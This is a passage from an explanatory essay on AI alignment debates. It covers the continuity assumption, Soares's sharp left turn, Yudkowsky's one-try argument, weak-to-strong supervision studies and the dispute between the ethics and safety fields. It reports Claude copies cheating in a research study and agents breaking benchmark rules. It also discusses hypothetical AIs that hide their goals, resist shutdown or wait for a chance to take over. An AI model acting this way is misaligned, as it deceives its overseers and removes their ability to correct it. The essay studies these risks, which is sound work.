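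Paul Christiano defended the premise about techniques in November 2016. He thought people might build "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that needs no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and he called the work of aligning it prosaic AI alignment. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 per cent, which looks cautious today because the leading models still use deep learning. Even if AGI needed new ideas, he expected it to use many existing techniques too, and to share their problems.

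Christiano also thought researchers could begin at once. Nobody in 2016 knew how to align prosaic AGI, and he didn't expect the experience of building it to supply the missing ideas, though it might make researchers several times more efficient. He calculated the most they could lose by not knowing which design would be built. If each possible design needs a completely different approach and the most likely one has probability p, researchers who prepare for that design have a probability p of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make them at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is 25 per cent. Not knowing the design could by itself make early work worth less than a tenth of later work only if every design had less than a 10 per cent chance.

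Some of MIRI's researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, because the claim covers every method anyone might think of. If the claim was true, he thought people should find out quickly, since only coordination between developers or governments could then prevent a catastrophe.

### The continuity assumption

Similar techniques alone do not ensure that safety methods will hold for stronger systems. If one training run could turn a harmless chatbot into a system that outclasses every human expert, tests on the chatbot would be of little use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists approximate continuity among the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan. This means that general abilities grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers add computing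 power, data and research effort.

The assumption is about these inputs, not about time. If AI takes over much of AI research, research effort could grow enormously within months, and abilities with it, without violating the assumption. So METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't contradict it. But faster progress does leave people less time to test each model before the next one arrives. Shah and colleagues expected that AI would eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety for that work to keep up.

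Continuity lets researchers test their methods on each new model and discover mistaken beliefs that only show up as models improve. It also means that a method needs to work only on AI that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not on arbitrarily capable AI. A developer who sees a dangerous ability approaching can prepare for it, for example by strengthening a model's containment before it can copy itself out. DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, covers AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left the new risks of superintelligence to later work, so they did not claim that present methods would hold for it.

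Shah and colleagues could accept jumps in ability that don't take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, are rare enough to handle with emergency work, and stay within a narrow skill. A completely different approach to AI would force a rethink. A threshold effect, in which some level of coherent reasoning unlocks many abilities at once, might also force one, though they thought this unlikely to have much impact. They also worried that users might find a trick that greatly improves a model after its release, giving everyone access to untested abilities.

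The evidence for continuity is fairly good but does not rule out unpleasant surprises. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who predicted scores on broad collections of tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues did much better, predicting average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the computing power. On single tasks, jumps from guessing to more than 90 per cent were very rare. Both examples that Shah and colleagues give followed an increase of roughly ten times or more in training computing power.

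Some apparent jumps in ability come from how people measure it. Suppose an answer has 20 parts, a model gets each part right independently with probability p, and the examiner gives credit only if every part is right. The model's expected score is then p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Marking each part of an answer shows a model improving steadily, while marking only whole answers can make it seem to go suddenly from useless to good. Critics of the idea that abilities "emerge" suddenly have explained many apparent cases this way. But Shah and colleagues conceded that people often care about the whole answer. Steady progress in ability can also bring a sudden increase in danger, because a break-in that takes 20 steps succeeds only if every step does.

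### Passing a method from one model to the next

If abilities grow smoothly, a safety method only has to last until the next model, as in OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. The post discussed in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives the example of GPT-5.4, which didn't need the techniques that aligned GPT-3, only ones that could handle the step up from about GPT-5.2.

This makes the task easier, but every step in a long chain must then go safely. A step goes safely if the method still works, or if it fails visibly and people repair it. If each step independently has probability q of going safely, the probability that all n steps do is qⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61 per cent when q is 99 per cent and about 95 per cent when q is 99.9 per cent.

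Increasing capability in smaller steps helps only if it makes a hidden failure at each step rare enough to outweigh the larger number of steps. That seems likely for a fault such as poor judgement in unfamiliar situations, which people can catch in mild form. For a fault that the model conceals, the size of the steps may make very little difference.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations much better than its goals do. He expected that an AI would at some point become able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without having practised its most impressive feats in training. He called this the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the training that had made the AI behave well would stop working at the same time.

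His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, which produced hunger and sexual desire but not an interest in genetics. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They continued to enjoy food and sex, and invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

Soares also gave a reason to expect the same of machines. An AI learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because the same logic and arithmetic apply everywhere. If its arithmetic is bad, it will keep running into trouble until training corrects it. No comparable pressure pushes it towards the goals its designers want, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Staying switched on is also useful for almost any goal, which gives a capable AI a reason to abandon a trained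 habit of accepting shutdown.

He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI to leave a video game whenever certain characters tell it to, avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well. The AI passes every test, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the methods that taught the AI to reason carefully keep working, but those that taught it to accept shutdown do not, and it starts to deceive people when that is useful.

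The turn could happen without an AI redesigning itself. Soares pointed out that people far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains.

Christiano thought animal breeding was a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can shape an AI deliberately. If people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), they would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the whole range of present human behaviour. He thought this could plausibly fail at abilities far beyond that range. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), argued that the human leap in abilities had causes specific to evolution. People learn during their lives, which lets their abilities grow far faster than natural selection can change their genes. A developer who finds a fault in a model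 can retrain it within days, so its abilities have less chance to grow faster than training can correct it.

Soares accepted that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and adjust an AI's training, but he didn't think the current proposals were good enough. The analogy shows that abilities have outgrown the goals behind them at least once, but it gives little idea of how likely that is when a designer is watching for it. Apes also had no way to learn what natural selection "wanted", whereas a modern language model can read a description of what its developers want. It can still fail to act on that description, as the agents that knowingly broke ExploitGym's rules showed.

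Some researchers make the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much freedom an AI will have. If people constantly check and correct an AI's work, its goals are less likely to drift than if it learns by itself for months. Byrnes was still mostly pessimistic. Companies have good reasons to give AI more freedom, since constant checking uses up much of the labour that AI is supposed to save.

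### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has an argument that doesn't depend on a sudden turn. *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, says that people must solve alignment "on the first critical try", because failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares developed this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrasting what they call Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried. In outline:

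- People can safely experiment only on AI that could not defeat them.
- Such an AI has no realistic chance of taking over, so no experiment can show what it would do with one.
- If an AI that does have the chance turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
- Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions that nobody has been able to test.

Soares uses an analogy in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) to illustrate why experiments on weaker systems may not show how stronger ones will behave. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as the pretend dictator of your town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he will do once the army takes his orders.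 You could try to stage a realistic fake of the national dictatorship, but you would need a good theory of Bob's mind to know whether it would convince him.

Another of Soares's examples is Newton's mechanics, which made superb predictions but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the orbit of Mercury. At speed v, an object's true momentum is greater than Newton's figure by a factor of

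γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Newton's figure is therefore short by a factor of 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light, 1.15 at half and 2.3 at nine-tenths. A space agency that built steadily faster probes would discover the problem long before its fastest launch. The example works at least as well for people who believe in gradual testing, unless something hides the error. Nothing in physics conceals such errors, but an AI that wanted to avoid correction might conceal its goals.

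Anyone who accepts this argument also has as much reason to distrust theoretical work such as agent foundations as to distrust tests on current models. Soares wrote that even a mature science of artificial minds would have to work on its first high-stakes use, and that most theories don't. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop building more powerful AI, not to switch from experiments to theory.

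### How many tries there will be

In 2022, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier tries. He thought Yudkowsky often treated these as the same claim. He argued that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour. He also thought developers would not need to leap from low intelligence to high at any point, because they keep training a system as its abilities increase.

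Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities and waits. Christiano replied that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could hide its abilities for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could hide its goals, since it could do excellent work for years while waiting for a better opportunity.

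Christiano thought an abrupt takeover by AI was quite possible. He also thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures would not force them to solve it in time. He believed people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer the most important questions. This was a large concession, because he had done so much to establish the experimental approach.

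Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, was more optimistic than the 2025 book. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he objected that there would be a long series of Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and others might run a town and then a province, all with real power. For the last Bob to take everyone by surprise, every earlier one would have to hide his intentions perfectly while unable to do anything else perfectly. Barak found this very unlikely, and said that if people failed, it would be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

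Yudkowsky answered that even if progress is gradual, people still have to apply what they learned when mistakes were survivable to conditions in which they aren't. Another participant thought this argument too abstract to settle anything, because conditions always differ in some way and the difference may not affect whether a machine works. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

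For takeover, the difference probably does matter, because it changes what the AI stands to gain by betraying people. A participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that danger can stay close to zero while abilities rise steadily, and then climb steeply. In the 20-step break-in, an AI that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time almost never succeeds, and if it understands this, it has no reason to try. At 99 per cent, it usually succeeds. Tests run while the break-in was still almost certain to fail would find that the AI always behaved well.

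That holds only if the AI is patient. Barak expected any tendency to act covertly to appear early, in AI systems that misjudge their chances or have goals short of taking over the world. The record so far supports Barak's view, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for better odds. But one participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that Anthropic's methods for detecting hidden goals rely heavily on its models being unable to conceal them, and that these methods were becoming less reliable as the models improved. Taylor and colleagues had ruled out this kind of solution as unsatisfactory ten years earlier.

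Barak granted that if AI ran much of the world's infrastructure and all of it turned malicious at once, it could cause human extinction. Barak also thought people might explain away the failures they saw. In its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lawfare listed three questions they had not settled: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually win.

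### Experiments with weak supervisors

Researchers can't yet watch people supervise a superintelligence, but they can have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They then test it against the correct answers. Let W be the weak model's score, S the strong model's score after this training, and C the score the strong model reaches if it trains on correct answers instead. The share of the gap that it recovers is

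(S − W)/(C − W).

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent and the strong model could reach 80, a strong model that scores 70 has recovered half the gap. A strong model that only copies its supervisor, mistakes included, also scores 60 and recovers none of it.

OpenAI introduced this kind of experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as part of its work on superalignment. The main result was that the strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models.

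Later theory helps explain how a student can outperform its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student does better because it fails to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and it loses this advantage if it trains so long that it learns to copy them.

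The student also needs a good deal of prior knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a strong model without pre-training can't learn from a weak supervisor, because random errors in the labels outweigh the useful signal. The weak labels seem mostly to point the student to knowledge it already has. That is encouraging for supervising language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, but less so for tasks that nobody has written about.

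The most informative follow-up came from Anthropic, where Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The study used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours over five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a cost of about $18,000.

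Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, also reports how two of Claude's methods did on new kinds of task:

| Method | Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best one tuned by people | Judging chat answers | 0.23 |
| Claude's best | Judging chat answers | 0.97 |
| Claude's best | Mathematics | 0.94 |
| Claude's best | Coding | 0.47 |
| Claude's second best | Mathematics | 0.75 |
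| Claude's second best | Coding | Made matters worse |

Wen and colleagues then tested directly whether one of the successful methods would carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's own training system. The method failed, adding only half a point to the score, too little to distinguish from chance. It works by estimating when the weak supervisor is probably wrong and then relying more on the strong model's own opinion. Sonnet 4's opinions, at least as the researchers measured them, gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions in too simple a way, and they tried only one method, so a better attempt might succeed. Still, the failure is a reason not to read too much into the 0.97 score.

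The copies of Claude also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the supervisor. On the coding task, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they knew what an acceptable solution looked like. They might not know that if the methods were too strange for them to follow.

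A supervisor may also do better if it doesn't have to give the answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticizes the strong model's work instead of labelling it. The strong model's performance improved both when it only read the criticisms and when researchers used them to train it. Finding a flaw in a proof is often easier than writing the proof or judging it as a whole, so criticism might let humans supervise stronger systems than labels can.

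### What a weak supervisor can't stand in for

The strong model in Wen and colleagues' main experiment is tiny by 2026 standards, and even Sonnet 4 is far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about. A larger experiment would narrow that gap but wouldn't address some other differences.

The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how well the student did. For work beyond the best human experts, there may be no known answers to compare against. People could still check a mathematical proof by computer or test whether a drug cures patients, but they could not easily check a plan for governing a country or the claim that the next AI will be safe.

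Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. Language models train on text that contains many human misconceptions, so a student model may learn to predict what its human supervisor will believe instead of what is true. The student would then disagree with its supervisor less, and in theory that disagreement helps the student.

The most important limitation of these experiments is that the student had nothing to gain by fooling its teacher. They measure whether a strong model can work out what a weak supervisor is trying to teach, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly worry about an AI that understands this but has other plans. Researchers could run a harder and more relevant test by training a student to resist its supervisor and seeing which methods overcome the resistance, though that resistance would still be designed by people rather than arising on its own.

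### Observations that would count for each side

A model's good behaviour by ordinary standards is weak evidence that safety methods will hold for stronger systems. Barak expects alignment to improve as researchers learn, and Soares expects AI to do better and better on alignment tests until the turn, when alignment fails. If both put the chance that the next model will behave well at 90 per cent, seeing it behave well doesn't change the odds between their views.

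A better test would be to choose a safety method in advance and apply it unchanged to several generations of models. If it kept working as the models became much more capable, and on tasks too hard for its supervisors, that would be strong evidence that methods tested on weaker systems hold for stronger ones. One team could also secretly train hidden goals into a series of models and have another team look for them. If the second team's success rate held steady as the models improved, that would support Barak's view, while a falling rate would support Yudkowsky and Soares, particularly if the models had started to recognise the search.

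In the 2025 book's story, an AI becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment method will work one day and fail completely after a run like that. It would be serious evidence against gradual repair if a method that had worked for years failed all at once, without any earlier increase in smaller failures, or if general ability jumped without a matching increase in computing power, data or research.

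Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change the other side's expectations. One participant wanted to see models almost never fail safety tests that are within their abilities, including tests of whether they lie in their reasoning or delete people's code. Companies say they will keep such problems under control, and the participant wanted to see them do it in the easy cases first. Another warned that researchers who aim for zero failures will treat every lower failure rate as progress, even if the remaining failures are the ones that matter. The first participant also suggested, as another form of evidence, that humans completely understand the language model GPT-2 Small, which is very small by today's standards.

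Soares wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view. He might also change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't define those thresholds and only hoped to recognize them. He admitted this was inconvenient, because people who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late. He added that a full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would obviously change his mind, but too late to affect what he worked on.

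## Whether the two kinds of research compete, and how to divide effort between them

Safety methods that work on existing AI only partly carry over to stronger AI, and the field has limited people, money and public attention. Researchers therefore have to choose between present and future systems, and people on each side have accused the other of drawing these resources away.

### Two opposite accusations

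In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article, that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant sexism, racism and other discrimination in the systems that categorise people and choose the advertisements they see. Warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had by then attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. That October, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued more specifically that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

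Other critics have repeated the charge since. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, Lennard (2026) replied in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that such talk was a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believed. The executives' calls came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

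Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports a related complaint from Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry. Gebru thinks companies advertise their systems as superintelligent when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. She also thinks they lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

The writer Ben Hoffman thought near-term work was drawing money and attention away from long-term safety research. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that people worried about superintelligence had persuaded donors to help, but that the donors had then funded the wrong thing. OpenAI's main strategy was to hire top researchers to make AI more capable. If this work led towards superintelligence, Hoffman expected it to make a race with DeepMind more likely. He thought it more likely that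 the work would not lead there, in which case OpenAI was presenting short-term work as a route to safe superintelligence and diverting resources from organisations that studied the problem directly, such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

His main evidence was Open Philanthropy's new grant to OpenAI, which was the funder's largest ever and exceeded its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two similar organisations combined. Serving on OpenAI's board would take time that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, could have spent on other safety work. Hoffman also expected OpenAI to dominate the public image of AI safety, which would make it harder for talented newcomers to find the groups that worked on long-term alignment.

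### What would have to be true

Both accusations depend on what would have happened otherwise. Crawford's accusation holds only if talk of superintelligence takes attention, money or researchers away from present harms and doesn't attract enough new support to make up for the loss. Hoffman's holds only if OpenAI's donors and staff would otherwise have supported long-term alignment, and if their contributions to OpenAI were much less useful for it.

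Warnings about superintelligence may divert effort from present harms, but they may also attract new effort to those harms by making AI a bigger subject. They reduce the total effort on present harms only if they divert more than they attract.

A falling share of the field proves very little about whether the two kinds of research compete. If research on present harms grows from 80 projects out of 100 to 160 out of 400, its share drops from 80 to 40 per cent while the number of projects doubles. But the doubling doesn't prove that warnings about superintelligence were harmless, because without them there might have been 200 projects.

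In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum gave a reason to think that d is small for one important group of donors, those who care mainly about the distant future. He pointed out that they compare advanced AI with other threats to that future, such as nuclear war and global warming. If they lost interest in superintelligence, they would probably turn to those threats and not to biased hiring software. Large funders also support other causes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made its largest ever grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in August 2026, according to Manifund, a charity funding platform.

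The argument is weaker for newspapers and lawmakers. A parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has less time for each topic if it discusses both extinction and hiring software.

### What the public thinks after reading about extinction

The best direct test concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

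Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should be less worried about immediate harms than the control group. The table shows how much their ratings of these harms differed from the control group's.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
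|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would the impact be? | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
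| How large would the impact be? | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false positives on average if the headlines had no effect.

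Only one of the seven differences suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the threshold and didn't recur in June's larger sample. The headlines did make people more inclined, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Even so, June participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

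This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but a funder with a fixed budget can't spend more on one kind of research without spending less on something else. Participants also read five headlines once, which is different from following years of news coverage. Crawford and Calo were worried about researchers being distracted, and Gebru's complaint is about the law. A survey of the public can't show how a foundation chose its grants, what a laboratory did with its computers or why a bill failed.

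Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns based on it had not mobilised people for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. On that evidence, campaigners against superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms. MIRI already does this in its daily news service.

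### What researchers and funders did next

Research on present harms grew a great deal after 2016, when Crawford complained about all the conferences on superintelligence. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected the papers of the two main conferences on AI ethics, the field that deals with discrimination, accountability and similar problems. Both conferences started in 2018, and together they had published 1,770 papers by July 2025. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it.

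Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,959 on ethics, 2,874 on safety and 609 that combined the two. The count somewhat favours ethics, because two of the twelve are ethics conferences and safety researchers publish much of their work elsewhere. But with totals this close, neither field is obviously short of researchers. Either could still lack money or political influence, which paper counts don't measure.

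The evidence for Hoffman's accusation is mixed. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, but later that year it also gave MIRI a much larger grant than before. Hoffman noted that Open Philanthropy didn't think OpenAI was short of money and mainly wanted Karnofsky to be a good influence there, so it is doubtful that the money OpenAI received would otherwise have gone to alignment theory.

OpenAI's safety researchers also produced work that mattered for later systems, above all the 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences. One reader replied to Hoffman that people would take safety more seriously if it came from an organisation that also did excellent capabilities research. MIRI had said much the same about OpenAI the year before.

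The history of OpenAI's superalignment team makes Hoffman's worry about talent look more justified. The team attracted people who wanted to work on superintelligence, but it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Researchers who join a company depend on its priorities. Hoffman probably picked the wrong one of his two cases, because OpenAI's work did lead to general-purpose systems. In that case, his main objection was that OpenAI would speed up a race, not that it would waste money.

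### Actions that serve both sides

Baum thought the argument itself was using up energy. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he proposed actions that would help with both present and future AI (Baum 2016), and he developed them in the 2018 paper. He called the two camps presentists and futurists. He thought it more important to distinguish people who build AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society, since both camps can belong to the second group.

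His proposals concerned researchers' attitudes, technical work and government:

- If more AI researchers care about the effects of their work, more of them will be available to study any given harm. Baum expected such attitudes to last, so that researchers who were used to thinking about existing AI would apply the same habits to advanced AI when it arrived.
- Some technical problems arise at every level of ability. A military drone sent to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not attack people. Both designers have to prevent side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was Baum's main example of research on such problems.
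- Governments that make rules for existing AI will hire people who understand it, and will have their help when more advanced AI needs rules.

Baum thought it would usually be best to lead with near-term issues, because more AI researchers and officials were interested in them.

The proposal about attitudes assumes that people who try to benefit society generally succeed. Baum called this reasonable, but Hoffman had just described what he saw as a counterexample, in which OpenAI's founders meant well but made the problem worse. Baum also accepted that some technical research serves only one side. For example, logical induction does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. A right of appeal could, but it would not help control a superintelligence.

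Ethics and safety researchers can study the same topic with different aims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven areas of risk that both groups study, including distributional shift, misuse and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. On the last of these, ethics researchers mostly want explanations that someone affected by a decision can understand and act on, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. A tool that traces a calculation through a network's layers may help greatly with monitoring but be useless to someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan.

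In one attempt to bring the groups together, the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna helped organise a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2019. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes how the organisers grouped fairness with reward hacking and side effects, because all three involve defining what a system is for. The hospital algorithm, which was unfair because its developers had chosen the wrong target, shows why this grouping makes sense.

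Such contacts have not merged the fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of the co-author links in their data stayed within safety or within ethics. They trace the split partly to the distraction argument and partly to an opposite complaint, that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. But the fields are less separate than one might conclude from that percentage, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both.

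Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures are becoming more alike, mainly because safety papers increasingly resemble ethics papers. They warned that some of the similarity may come from researchers writing with the same AI tools.

### Agreement on policies without agreement on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were more interested in policy. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not why, and set that disagreement aside because it is unlikely to end soon and something needs doing. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

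They thought the two camps could agree on policies about military AI, publishing research that others might misuse, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities shape what people believe. Someone worried about the present might support a law restricting that last technology because of surveillance, and someone worried about the distant future might support the same law for fear that a government could use the technology to make its own values permanent.

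Stix and Maas base their case for cooperation on the history of other technologies. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence government policy. These are a few selected cases, and many other factors affected each outcome, so they are suggestive at best.

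Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement like this can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out its limits. For example, the two voters might disagree as soon as somebody proposed exempting small systems from the law. One of them cares a lot that a small system may already be manipulating millions of people, but the other might accept the exemption because such a system can't take over a country.

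The agreement is also a stopgap, and it may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. If it is carelessly worded, the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, when they need something like a certification scheme with named tests.

A further limit is that laws and research budgets work differently. Two people can both vote for a law without either giving anything up, but a foundation that has agreed on every shared project must still decide how to spend the rest of its money.

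### How effort is divided now

Counts of safety and ethics papers don't show how researchers divide their time between present and future systems, because most work counted as AI safety is now about present systems. In a more detailed classification, a language model used titles and abstracts to sort 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It identified 2,328 papers on AI safety, not counting work on fairness. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

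| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 657 | 28% |
| Attacks on models and resistance to them | 584 | 25% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Everything else | 206 | 9% |

Researchers can study nearly all of these topics by experimenting on existing models. The main exception is agent foundations, which accounts for about one paper in 86. These conferences underrepresent theory, since much of it appears in blog posts and reports, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it fully. Of the approaches that OpenAI and MIRI favoured in 2016, researchers have overwhelmingly chosen experiments.

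Some researchers, such as those who study scalable oversight, experiment on existing models largely to prepare for stronger ones.

The number of people has grown too. By one estimate, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work in 2025, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. According to a comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the technical topics with the most people are experimental ones, such as aligning language models, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions) and robustness.

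Much of the growth in papers comes from newcomers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. This is evidence against a fixed pool of safety researchers and makes both accusations of diversion less plausible, though some newcomers might otherwise have studied fairness.

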